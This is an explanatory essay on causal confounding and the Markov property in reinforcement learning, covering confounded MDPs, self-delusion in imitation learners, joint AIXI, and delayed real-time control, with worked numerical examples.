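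Another possibility is that more persistent errors sometimes make the observations closer to Markov. Suppose a signal keeps 90% of its value at each step and then receives a fresh random shock, and the sensor's error does the same. Their sum also keeps 90% of its value and receives a fresh shock, so the readings are exactly Markov. They would not be Markov if the errors were independent from one step to the next. A score that falls as persistence rises could therefore be correct in some of the eight cases.

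Mysore's clearest result comes from CartPole with both velocities hidden, where the score was 0.42. An agent that saw only the current observation earned a reward of 43 out of a possible 500, while one that also saw the previous two observations earned the full 500. With nothing hidden, the score was zero and both agents earned 500.

Yet the score was only 0.002 when the data came from a random policy, even though the same velocities were missing. Mysore suggests that a trained agent stays in a narrow range of situations where velocity matters more. A low score may reflect the behaviour of the agent that collected the data, as with the robot that only pulled the door handle. The score's error rates are also unknown, so there is no principled threshold for calling a state Markov.

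### What a passed test leaves open

Even with unlimited data and varied behaviour, a perfect test would not settle the causal question. Xu and colleagues show with a simple example that a process can have more than one minimal state. In their example, X_t is a Markov chain with values 0 and 1, Y_t = 1 − X_t, and the agent earns a reward when its action matches X_t. Either variable on its own is a minimal Markov state.

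Let X be a valve that is open (1) or closed (0), and let Y be a warning lamp that lights when the valve is closed. An agent that watches only the lamp can earn every reward. As with the gauge's needle, though, switching the lamp on by hand has no effect on the valve or on whether the lamp is lit an hour later. All three methods use only the record, so they would give the same result if the lamp controlled the valve.

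## Hidden causes shared by actions and next states

The warning lamp predicts the valve's state, but switching the lamp on by hand does nothing to the valve. A record can also mislead an agent about the effects of actions, even though the agent can choose those actions. This happens when something hidden influences both the recorded actions and what follows them.

Zhang and Bareinboim (2016), in *Markov Decision Processes with Unobserved Confounders*, describe such cases with a structural causal model. Each time step has its own hidden variable U_t, and three equations determine what happens:

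A_t = f_A(S_t, U_t)

R_{t+1} = f_R(S_t, A_t, U_t)

S_{t+1} = f_S(S_t, A_t, U_t)

An ordinary MDP has no equation for the action, because it doesn't specify who acts or why. The first equation here describes how the person who produced the record chose each action, and that person may have seen U_t. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's examples, an official decides who gets a place on a job-training scheme. The official considers each applicant's health and family circumstances but doesn't record them, and both also affect the applicant's later salary.

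### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose a patient with a chronic illness has one attack a month. Each attack is equally likely to be severe or mild, whatever the earlier attacks were like. The doctor can see which kind it is, and treats 80% of severe attacks and 20% of mild ones. The probability that the patient is well by the end of the month depends on how severe the attack was and whether it was treated.

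| Attack | Treated | Not treated |
|---|---|---|
| severe | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| mild | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Treatment raises the probability by 0.2 for both kinds of attack. But the hospital's database contains only the treatment and the patient's condition at the end of each month. Of the treated attacks, 80% are severe, so the proportion that end well is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

Of the untreated attacks, only 20% are severe, and the proportion that end well is

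0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62

Withholding treatment therefore looks better in the data. If someone assigned treatment without looking at the patient, half the attacks in each group would be severe, and the proportions would be 0.70 with treatment and 0.50 without.

An agent that learned from the database would never treat anyone. It would expect 62% of months to end well, but only 50% would. The doctors, who treat half of all attacks, achieve 60%. A larger database would not help, because it would only make the estimates of 58% and 62% more precise.

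### Two kernels, both Markov

Let the state be the patient's condition at the start of the month. The database then has the Markov property because each attack's severity is independent of the past. A treated month ends well with probability 0.58, whatever happened in earlier months. The property also holds if an outsider assigns the treatment, but the probability is then 0.70. Bareinboim and colleagues make the general point that the Markov property can hold both in recorded data and under intervention while the two sets of transition probabilities differ. A test of the Markov property therefore can't detect the problem.

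Their own example is a shop whose manager decides each day whether to restock. A hidden error, which occurs on 90% of days, reverses both the manager's decision and the next day's stock level. In the records, when the stock is low and the manager doesn't restock, the stock is full the next day with probability 0.1. If a computer program makes that decision regardless of the error, the probability is 0.82.

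The manager's records also show an average profit of 0.1 a day for both decisions at both stock levels, but the program's best policy actually earns 0.82 a day and its worst earns 0.18. Because the four averages are equal, they give no reason to prefer any policy, although Bareinboim and colleagues say that the policy learned from the records is suboptimal. The hospital's data are worse because they make the wrong action look better.

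Bareinboim and colleagues prove that every model of this kind has a counterpart with the same recorded transition probabilities and average rewards but different ones under intervention. A counterpart to our hospital would be a second hospital where doctors toss a coin to decide on treatment, and the treatment itself lowers the chance of ending the month well from 0.62 to 0.58. The two databases would look the same, but the first hospital should treat all its patients and the second should treat none.

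The probabilities under intervention don't determine the recorded ones either. If the doctors at the first hospital started choosing actions by coin toss, experiments there would still give 0.70 and 0.50, but the database would now show those figures too. A learner therefore needs to know how people chose the actions in its data.

The database has the Markov property only because the doctors decide from the patient's current condition and the severity of the attack. Suppose instead that they treat every severe attack, but treat a mild one only if the patient was ill at the start of the previous month. If a treated patient was well at the start of the previous month, the attack must be severe, and the patient will be well at the end of the current month with probability 0.5. If the patient was ill then, the attack is equally likely to be severe or mild, and the probability is 0.7. The database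 is no longer Markov, although the illness behaves as before. Earlier health and current severity both have arrows into the treatment, so conditioning on the treatment opens the path between them.

### A hidden cause that lasts

Now suppose severity is a permanent trait, so that each patient has only severe attacks or only mild ones. The doctors treat as they did at first. Consider two patients who are well after one month and receive treatment in the second. The doctor treated one of them in the first month but not the other. For the patient treated in both months, the odds of severe to mild are

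(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8) : (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.320 : 0.036

so the probability that the patient is a severe case is 0.90, and the second month ends well with probability 0.54. For the patient treated only in the second month, the odds are

(0.2 × 0.3 × 0.8) : (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.048 : 0.112

which gives a 0.30 probability of a severe case and a 0.78 probability that the second month ends well. The patients have the same current state and action but different prospects, so the record is not Markov. It also looks as if the first month's treatment does harm a month later, when it has no effect on the second month at all.

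Intervening on the treatment doesn't restore the Markov property. If every patient gets treatment every month, those who are well after both of the first two months have a 0.81 probability of being well after the third, compared with 0.61 for those who were ill after the first month and well after the second. The probabilities differ because the first month's result is evidence about the hidden severity.

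| Severity | Who chooses the treatment | Is the record Markov? | Does it show the effect of treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| new each month | a coin toss | yes | yes |
| new each month | a doctor who sees the severity | yes | no |
| permanent | a coin toss | no | yes |
| permanent | a doctor who sees the severity | no | no |

Zhang and Bareinboim describe their model and the POMDP as complementary. A POMDP need not involve confounding, while their model has confounding but keeps the Markov property. Schulte and Poupart instead treat confounded MDPs as a type of POMDP. This also works, because a modeller can always make severity part of the hidden state, but the belief update then has to count the doctor's choices as evidence about severity. In the calculation above, observing each treatment multiplied the odds that the case was severe by four.

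### Learning from one's own actions

Confounding is a standard concern in economics but has received less attention in reinforcement learning. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, attributes this to the fields' different data sources. Economists mostly study choices that people made for their own reasons, while reinforcement learning researchers have usually had a simulator in which they could try any action. Schulte and Poupart argue from four premises that an agent learning from its own interaction with an environment can treat ordinary conditional probabilities as causal.

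Causes don't come after their effects. So if an action and the next state are still correlated once we know the agent's observations, either the action affects the next state or something hidden affects both.

The second is the theorem about direct causes used earlier to justify setting a state. If the learner observes every direct cause of the action, then seeing the action and imposing it give the same probabilities for what follows:

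P(s' | o, a) = P(s' | o, do(a))

Here o stands for everything the agent's choice depends on, including its beliefs about what it can't see.

The third is that an agent learning online (from its own interaction) learns from the same observations it acts on. This remains true if it explores by choosing a random action one time in ten, or if it learns from stored experience that its own earlier policies produced. It can be false if the agent learns from someone else's record. For example, a self-driving car might learn from drone footage of human drivers who braked because they saw brake lights ahead, but the footage doesn't show those lights.

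The fourth premise is that an agent is "transparent to itself", meaning it knows the causes of its own actions. Together with the third, this implies that the learner observes all the direct causes of the actions in its data. The theorem then applies to rewards as well as next states, so the Bellman equation gives causally correct values.

Schulte and Poupart illustrate the difference with a simplified hockey model. A player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and scores if the goalkeeper is unfit, which happens half the time. A coach who can't tell which players are healthy sees half of these shots go in. But if the coach orders every player near the goal to shoot, half of them are injured and can't score, so only a quarter of the shots go in. A player who learns from experience knows their own health, and healthy players score with half their shots whether they choose to shoot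 or the coach tells them to.

The coach's error also affects long-run values. Suppose the coach wants to evaluate a policy of shooting half the time when close to the goal. If the player doesn't shoot, the team keeps the puck near the goal with probability 0.5. The Bellman equation gives a value of 1/3 of a goal with the recorded scoring rate, but 1/6 with the rate under intervention.

Learning from recorded data can also avoid confounding. Schulte and Poupart mention the Go program AlphaGo, which first learned from games between human masters. They argue that the learner has access to the causes of the masters' moves because both players can see the whole board. This is convincing for the next board position, which follows from the rules, but less convincing for who wins, because strong players tend both to choose certain moves and to play well afterwards.

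### When an agent doesn't know why it acts

People often don't know what causes their own actions. Bareinboim and colleagues cite neuroscience research suggesting that subconscious activity can influence a decision several seconds before the person is aware of making it. If the same hidden influence also affects the outcome, learning from one's own experience does not prevent confounding.

Zhang and Bareinboim describe a hypothetical doctor who measures a patient's level of corticosteroid, a hormone, and decides whether to give a drug. The patient's mood and wealth influence the decision, perhaps without the doctor noticing, and also affect how well the drug works. When the hormone level is low, 25% of patients turn out healthy with the drug and 25% without it. If the doctor flips a coin to decide instead, both figures are 55%. The doctor's experience is first-hand, but the conditional probabilities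 drawn from it aren't causal, because the doctor doesn't know everything that influences the decision.

The coin toss removes the confounding, but it also discards useful information, because what the agent is inclined to do is evidence about the hidden factor. Zhang and Bareinboim credit this insight to 2015 work by Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl on problems with a single decision. To use this evidence, one interrupts the agent just before it acts, notes the intended action, and then chooses an action that may be different. For patients with a low hormone level, the probabilities of a healthy outcome are as follows.

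| Doctor's intention | Give the drug | Don't give the drug |
|---|---|---|
| give the drug | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| don't give the drug | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| ignored | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The best policy is to do the opposite of what the doctor intends. No policy based only on the hormone level can do better than 0.55.

Zhang and Bareinboim extend this idea to sequences of decisions by adding the intention, i, to the state. The value of taking action a and acting as well as possible afterwards is then

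Q(s, i, a) = E[R | s, i, do(a)] + γ Σ_{s',i'} P(s', i' | s, i, do(a)) maxₐ' Q(s', i', a')

The paper proves that the pair (s, i) of state and intention has the Markov property in its model, and that the best policy that uses the intention is never worse than the best one that ignores it. The two policies are equally good if there is no confounding. The doctor's past records already supply the entries where the action matches the intention, since nobody interfered in those cases, so only the other entries require experiments.

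In the simulation, a standard learning algorithm earned a total reward of about 13,300 over 250 episodes. It earned about 20,300 when it could use the intention, and about 20,600 when it also started with the doctor's records. The size of the gain depends on the invented probabilities, which made the intention very informative. The hormone level is much less useful. It shows which action is more likely to lead to a low level next time, but without the intention, a low level means a success rate of only 55% rather than 45%. In another version, where the doctor's instincts are always right, an algorithm that overrides them at random lowers the success rate for patients with a low hormone level from 85% to 55%.

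An intention can help predict the outcome without changing the best decision. In the example of monthly attacks, when the doctor intends to treat, the month ends well with probability 0.58 if the patient gets the treatment and 0.38 otherwise. When the doctor doesn't intend to treat, the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.62. Treatment raises the probability of a good month by 0.2 in both cases.

Schulte and Poupart's fourth premise is easier to satisfy for software. A program's action depends on its inputs, parameters, memory and random numbers, and a designer can record all of these. But the learner has to use the record. Suppose a robot pulls a door handle only when it remembers unlocking the door. If it learns only from what it sees and does, it will conclude that pulling the handle always opens a closed door. Leaving out the memory creates a hidden common cause, since the earlier turn of the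 key affects both the memory and the door.

A shared random number can cause the same problem. Suppose an agent presses a red button if a random number is below 0.5 and a blue one otherwise, and a game pays out if the same number is below 0.5, whichever button the agent presses. In the agent's experience, red always wins and blue always loses. If the agent chose without using the number, either button would win half the time. An agent that kept learning would discover this once it started pressing red every time and won only half its games, but an agent limited to the old record would not.

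### Correcting recorded data

The simplest remedy is to find the missing variable. If the severity of each attack is in the doctors' notes, we can calculate the effect of treatment separately for severe and mild attacks and average the results over all patients. This is called backdoor adjustment, and Bareinboim and colleagues use it for recorded data when the causal graph is known. For a hidden variable u that is new at each step, the formula is

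P(s' | s, do(a)) = Σᵤ P(u | s) P(s' | s, a, u)

The uncorrected record weights cases by P(u | s, a) instead of P(u | s), which gives severe cases a weight of 0.8 rather than 0.5 among treated attacks. With the right weights, treatment has a success rate of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70.

Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the Bellman equation holds in their model if the rewards and transition probabilities are those under intervention:

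v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) ( E[R | s, do(a)] + γ Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, do(a)) v(s') )

Suppose each month that ends well earns a reward of 1 and the discount rate is 0.9. This causal version of the equation gives a value of 7.0 for always treating and 5.0 for never treating. The ordinary version, applied to the hospital's uncorrected data, gives 5.8 for always treating and 6.2 for never treating.

Adjustment requires examples of every action for every kind of patient. If the doctors treated every severe attack, nobody could tell from the record what happens to severe cases without treatment. One solution is to choose some actions at random. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) does this in simulated tasks where several agents have to coordinate. The more often random actions replaced the demonstrators' choices, the fewer mistakes a learner made about which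 variables influence which.

Suppose a coin decides the treatment for half of all attacks at the hospital, and the doctors decide the rest as before. Then 65% of treated attacks are severe, and the success rates in the database are 0.64 with treatment and 0.56 without. These rates still understate the benefit of treatment, but they favour the right action. The two rates would be equal if the coin decided one case in six. If the hospital also recorded which cases the coin decided, it could get the correct figures of 0.70 and 0.50 from those cases alone.

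Ghosh's results also have a confounder, the randomness of the actions in the data. Across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate causal graphs made better predictions, but more random actions improved both the graphs and the predictions. When Ghosh compared models whose data had equally random actions, the association disappeared.

If nobody recorded the severity and experiments are impossible, the data can still put bounds on each action's success rate. Half the attacks at the hospital were treated, and 58% of those ended well, which contributes 0.29 to the success rate of treating everyone. We don't know how the untreated half would have fared with treatment, so they could add anything from 0 to 0.5. The success rate of treating everyone therefore lies between 0.29 and 0.79. By the same reasoning, the rate for treating nobody lies between 0.31 and 0.81. These ranges contain the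 true values, 0.70 and 0.50 respectively, but they overlap, so they don't show which action is better. An agent that chose the action with the better worst case would wrongly choose not to treat.

The ranges narrow if we make the plausible assumption that doctors tend to treat the sicker patients. Then the untreated patients would have done at least as well with treatment as the treated patients did, and the treated patients would have done no better without treatment than the untreated patients did. The range for treating everyone becomes 0.58 to 0.79, and the range for treating nobody becomes 0.31 to 0.62. They still overlap slightly, but the worst case is now much better for treating everyone than for treating nobody.

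In their work on sepsis, Lally and colleagues instead assume that knowing the hidden variable, diabetes, would change the odds of any next state by at most a factor of Δ. If Δ is 2, a probability of 0.5 could really be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3. To choose Δ, they hide each recorded vital sign in turn and measure how much the odds change. They then assume that diabetes changes the odds no more than the most influential vital sign does.

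Their method finds a policy with a worst-case version of the Bellman equation:

V_t(s) = maxₐ min_P ( R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s') V_{t+1}(s') )

Here P ranges over the transition probabilities that the assumption allows, given the patient's record. The calculation lets the hidden variable's influence differ at each step, even though a patient's diabetes persists. This makes the problem easier to solve, and the resulting values may be too low but never too high.

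The average improvements mentioned earlier were 7.4 ± 10.7 for diabetic patients and 5.0 ± 7.4 for the others. When the method ignored diabetes, it overestimated its own performance, especially for diabetic patients. For those patients, the limit taken from the vital signs gave values close to those obtained using the true influence of diabetes.

These results don't show that the method could correct the hospital's database. The method requires the kernel it starts with to be the average of the transition probabilities for diabetic and non-diabetic patients, weighted by each group's share of the population. This is true in the simulator because the researchers calculated the kernel from the true probabilities for both groups. In the hospital example, it would be true of 0.70 and 0.50 but not of 0.58 and 0.62, because severe attacks are half of all attacks but four fifths of the treated ones.

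## Agents that treat their own actions as evidence

The doctors in the hospital example knew how severe each attack was, so an onlooker who sees a doctor treat a patient can infer that the attack is probably severe. Suppose a program learns to imitate the doctors from hospital records that omit the severity, and then takes over from them. Its decision to treat a patient is not evidence that the attack is severe, but if it interprets its own decisions the way it interprets the doctors' decisions in the records, it will draw the same inference. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error a self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. It can affect any program that learns to continue sequences of actions and observations and then has to act, including a language model.

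### The prize-or-frog game

In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box the player opens, and o what the player finds. A model learns from many records of a and o that leave out θ.

In the records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. The model therefore learns that P(a) = 0.5 for each box and that P(prize | a) = 1. Both figures are correct predictions about the expert. But if the model now plays the game by choosing a box at random, and then uses the same figures to predict what it will find, it expects the prize with certainty. Its real chance is one half:

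P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(θ | a) P(prize | θ, a) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(prize | θ, a) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The second line is the backdoor adjustment from the previous section. The same difference appears in what the model infers about θ after it has opened the box:

P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) × **P(a | θ)** × P(o | θ, a) / Σ_θ' P(θ') × **P(a | θ')** × P(o | θ', a)

P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) × P(o | θ, a) / Σ_θ' P(θ') × P(o | θ', a)

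The factor in bold is the probability that the expert would open box a if the prize were in box θ. It belongs in the calculation when the expert chose the box, but not when the model did. If the model opens box 1 and finds the frog, the second formula correctly puts the prize in box 2. The first gives 0/0, because the expert never finds a frog.

The belief update for partially observable processes has no factor for the agent's choice of action, so it matches the second formula. Ortega and colleagues note that reinforcement learning normally treats an action as selecting a probability distribution, not as a random variable with its own probability. The error arises when a single model predicts both actions and observations.

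The right calculation also depends on the causal order. Suppose the player chooses a box first, and the host then puts the prize in it. The records would look the same, but choosing box 1 would cause the prize to be there, so P(prize | do(a)) would be 1. The model therefore can't determine from the records alone whether to discount its own actions as evidence.

### Failures that look like successes

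The error can grow over repeated actions. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An imitator has a correct model of the machine and the expert but doesn't know which arm is best.

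Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if arm 3 is not the best, so the probability that it is the best should fall from 0.20 to 0.08. But the expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best. An imitator that counts its own pull as evidence multiplies arm 3's odds against each other arm by 6 × 1/3 = 2, raising the probability to 0.33. After ten losing pulls of arm 3, it would be 99.6% sure that arm 3 is the best.

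Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. When the imitator counted its actions as evidence, it found the best arm in one run. In another, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, although that arm paid out only five times, and in the third it pulled a wrong arm 14 times. When it treated its actions as interventions, it chose the best arm in 14 of 15 pulls, counting the last five of each run. Three runs are too few to measure how often the error occurs, but the arithmetic explains why it persists.

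The corrected method is equivalent to Thompson sampling, a standard way of balancing exploration against reward. The agent draws a value of θ at random from its current beliefs and does what the expert would do if that value were true. Those beliefs depend only on the outcomes of the agent's actions.

### Factual and counterfactual teaching

An imitator usually has no explicit formula from which to delete a factor, so Ortega and colleagues propose training it with two signals. For observations, they use factual teaching, in which the model predicts what will happen next and receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened.

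To choose an action, the model predicts what the expert would do and samples from that prediction. The environment responds to the model's action. The expert, who knows θ, reveals what they would have done in the same position, and the model's penalty depends on the probability it gave to that action. This is counterfactual teaching, because the expert's action is never carried out.

Suppose the boxes stay as they are for a second round, and the model opens box 1 in the first. If it finds the frog, the expert's answer for the second round is box 2. If it finds the prize, the answer is box 1. The model can't see θ, so over many games its first choice is unrelated to where the prize is, and it learns to rely on what it found. Ortega and colleagues prove that an ideal learner ends up with the right probabilities, which treat all its past actions as interventions and all its past observations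 as evidence.

The method needs an expert who is available during training. If the model opens box 1 in a recorded game where the expert opened box 2, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. A record of another game that starts with box 1 can't replace it, because the prize may be in a different place. Ortega and colleagues call learning from records alone an open problem, and more records would not solve it.

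The error arises only if a hidden variable influences both the expert's actions and the observations. If the model can see θ, for example, treating its action as evidence makes no difference. The error is also small when the observations quickly reveal θ.

### Training on the model's own games

Another remedy works without an expert. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, prove that a model loses the false belief if it trains again on games that it played itself, with their real outcomes. In the expert's records, the probability of outcome s after action a is

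Σ_θ P(s | θ, a) × P(θ) × π(a | θ) / P(a)

where π is the expert's policy. In the prize-or-frog game, the ratio π(a | θ) / P(a) is 2 if box a contains the prize and 0 if it doesn't, so the probability of the prize is 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1. When the model plays without seeing θ, the ratio is 1, and its own records show a prize half the time. The new records have to replace the old ones, though. If the model trained on an equal mixture of the two, it would expect the prize with probability 0.75.

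Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock that has 15 on-off switches. The player flips one switch per turn, and the padlock opens when all the switches match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the last five are random. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so they never flip a switch twice. A small transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, learned from the experts' games and then trained further on its own.

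The researchers measured the gap between the model's predicted probability that the padlock would open and the true probability. By their measure, the gap would be 1.386 if the model were certain it would open when the true chance was one in four.

| Training | Error in forecasts | Padlocks opened |
|---|---|---|
| experts' games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| experts' games, then its own | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
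| random games only | not reported | 0.05% |

The forecasts improved a great deal, but the model opened hardly any more padlocks. A player who flips each of the five unknown switches at most once tries at most six of the 32 possible settings, and so succeeds at most 19% of the time. Both versions of the model may therefore have kept playing like experts who know the code, when they should have tried more settings.

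### Evidence about what kind of player one is

An action can also be misleading evidence about the agent's own later actions. In a second example from Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Choosing a heart in the first round gives a 50% chance of winning, whatever the player chooses later, and every other sequence loses.

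Suppose a model learns from people who play at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart, so only one in three winners started with a diamond. When asked to play like a winner, the model therefore starts with a diamond just one time in three, even though after a diamond it would choose two more and win. It makes its first choice as if a random player would make the rest.

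Further training helps here too. If the model repeatedly learns from its own winning games, the odds of starting with a diamond double each time, from 1:2 to 1:1 to 2:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy if the model starts with some chance of taking every action. In noughts and crosses, where a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5, two rounds of further training raised the average score of a model playing first from 0.71 to 0.83 against a random opponent.

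### Language models

Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined conversation in which a restaurant's chatbot keeps claiming to have cheeseburgers after a customer corrects it. They attribute this to the model learning from text by people who usually had reasons for what they wrote. If the model guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, it treats the guess as if someone who had seen the menu wrote it. Douglas and colleagues give a similar explanation of why a model might stick to a guess about who wrote a research paper, but they leave tests on full-scale language models for later work. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to parts of this explanation.

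A model's own mistakes can lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as more words arrived. The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. With more errors, the models were less accurate at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason at length before answering were not affected. The task is closer to the card game, because earlier errors are evidence that the writer is careless, and a model that predicts likely text will continue in the same way. It has no equivalent of the hidden prize, since the prompt contained everything the models needed.

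*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examined 100 cases of agents acting in ALFWorld, a simulated household. The agents had no strong belief about the fact in question until they acted, when they formed a strong but wrong one. It may be reasonable to expect an action to succeed before seeing the result, so this belief may not be a self-delusion, although it looks like one. The clearer fault is that the agents barely corrected the belief after feedback from the environment. The cases don't show how common this is, because the researchers selected ones where it had happened.

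A model can treat its own words differently only if it can recognise them. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that models trained only to predict text process their own text much like text from other models. After the further training that turns them into assistants, large models are noticeably more certain about the next word when continuing their own text. This shows that they recognise their own text in some sense, but not that they discount it as evidence. They could be more certain because they rely on what they have already written. The tests also used simple prompts, not long tasks that mix a model's words with documents and the output of other programs.

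One current training method resembles counterfactual teaching. In on-policy self-distillation, a model writes an answer, and a teacher that has also seen the solution shows how it would have continued. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, starting from a small model's failed attempts, the teacher reached the right answer in 77% of cases and the model in 37%. The paper proves that the best the model can do is match the average of the teacher's predictions over everything the teacher might have seen. In the prize-or-frog game, that means giving each box a probability of one half. The average treats the model's words as interventions, because the model wrote them without seeing the solution and they contain no extra evidence about it. But according to the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), giving the teacher the same information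 can help ordinary assistants and harm models that reason at length.

### An idealised agent that predicts its own actions

These examples involve learning from other people's actions, but an agent can also treat its own actions as evidence without having seen an expert. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Each of its hypotheses takes the actions as given and predicts only the percepts (observations and rewards), so AIXI never treats its own actions as evidence for or against a hypothesis.

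Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI whose hypotheses predict actions and percepts together as one sequence. A hypothesis therefore gains weight if it predicted what the agent did. Suppose that under one hypothesis the prize is in box 1 and the agent opens box 1 with probability 0.9, while under another the prize is in box 2 and the agent opens box 1 with probability 0.1. If both start with equal weight, choosing box 1 raises the agent's probability that the prize is there from 0.5 to 0.9. Wyeth and Hutter compare this to evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the world.

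They then consider an environment in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and each percept copies the action. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the next percept matching keeps falling below some fixed number less than 1, however long the sequence runs, so it never becomes reliably certain of a match. Ordinary AIXI does learn the pattern. The probability it gives to the whole run of matches never falls below a fixed positive number, which is possible only if its predictions approach certainty.

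The proof assumes that an adversary chooses a sequence of actions that no computer program could generate. Wyeth and Hutter make this assumption because joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can describe, so it isn't guaranteed to predict them. But joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence. It is unknown whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

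Joint AIXI reserves some probability for the sequence stopping. Rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols to add up to 1 reverses the result for deterministic environments. The agent's predictions then approach certainty in every deterministic environment it considers, whatever actions it takes. Together, the two results imply that even the original version eventually gives almost no probability to an incorrect percept. Its remaining uncertainty is about whether there will be another percept at all, which is a different problem from the imitator's false confidence about the prize.

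The positive result applies only in the long run, so it doesn't rule out early mistakes. It also doesn't cover random environments, such as a game in which the prize is hidden at random each round. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to such environments, but nobody has settled the question.

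## Environments that change while the agent computes

The standard reinforcement learning loop assumes that the environment does not change while the agent works out an action from the state it observed. This is true of chess without a clock but not of driving. Ramstedt and Pal (2019) write in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have often avoided the problem by pausing the simulator while the agent computes, or by making the computation so fast that the delay hardly matters.

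### A command that arrives one step late

Suppose a crane moves one metre left or right every second, and its controller needs a second to compute each command, so the command chosen in one second moves the crane in the next. The crane is at 5 m, and the controller now chooses "left". The crane will next be at 6 m if the previous choice was "right", or at 4 m if it was "left". The current position and the new command don't determine the next position, so position alone is not a Markov state.

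A record that pairs each new command with the next movement can also mislead a learner about causes. If the controller picks commands at random, the crane moves right half the time after either choice, and the commands seem to do nothing. If the controller repeats its previous command 90% of the time, and uses both commands equally often, the crane moves right 90% of the time after a new choice of "right". The new choice still has no effect on that movement, because the two are correlated only through the previous command, which influences both and is missing from the record.

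Ramstedt and Pal repair the state by adding the action already under way. The new state is x_t = (s_t, a_t), where a_t is the action now affecting the environment. Write c_t for the action that the agent is choosing in the meantime. The kernel is then

P(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, c_t) = P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) × 1[a_{t+1} = c_t]

The last factor is 1 if the new choice becomes the next action under way, and 0 otherwise. From (5 m, right), a choice of "left" always leads to (6 m, left), and the crane then returns to 5 m whatever the controller chooses next. How the crane first reached 5 m makes no difference. In the causal graph, the new choice has an arrow to the next action under way but none to the next position, because it can only affect positions after that one.

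Their equivalence theorem says that a policy acting on this enlarged environment, which waits, produces the same process of states and rewards as the policy acting on the original environment, which doesn't wait. The proof averages over the new choice. In both cases the probability of moving from (s, a) to (s', a') is

P(s' | s, a) × π(a' | s, a)

The policy π needs both the state and the action under way as input. With that input, methods designed for environments that pause while the agent computes still apply. Conversely, adding one bit that records whose turn it is makes a game like chess a real-time process in which every second step leaves the board unchanged.

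A simulation with a one-step delay confirms that the missing action matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2020) tested Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots, on the paper's simplest task. The algorithm did little better than chance when it received only the observations, but it learned the task when it also received the pending action.

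Even with the right state, the delay makes learning harder. Ramstedt and Pal found that Soft Actor-Critic did worse in the enlarged environments than in the original ones, which paused while the agent computed. The algorithm has to learn from data that a newly chosen action becomes the next action under way, which the designer already knows. Their own algorithm, Real-Time Actor-Critic, has this fact built in, and it learned faster and earned more reward in the real-time versions. In four of six robot tasks, it also outperformed Soft Actor-Critic working without a delay. Better handling of delays can't explain that result, and Ramstedt and Pal suggest that it comes from using a single network both to choose actions and to estimate their value.

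### Longer delays

Besides the time spent on computation, sensors take time to report and commands take time to reach the machine. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* that only the total delay matters for the agent's decision. Suppose the crane's position readings are two steps old and its commands take three steps to arrive. The controller then needs its last five commands. It uses the oldest two to work out where the crane is now, and the other three to predict where the crane will be when the next command takes effect.

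With a constant delay of m steps, the state is the latest observation together with the last m actions. If there are |S| possible observations and |A| actions, the number of enlarged states is

|S| × |A|^m

A crane with ten positions and two commands has 20 enlarged states with a delay of one step, 10,240 with a delay of ten and about 336 million with a delay of 25. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (Derman, Dalal and Mannor, 2021) reports a maze experiment in which a learner that kept a separate entry for each enlarged state ran out of memory when the delay exceeded 15 steps. A neural network doesn't need a separate entry for each state, but it still has to learn the effect of a long queue of commands.

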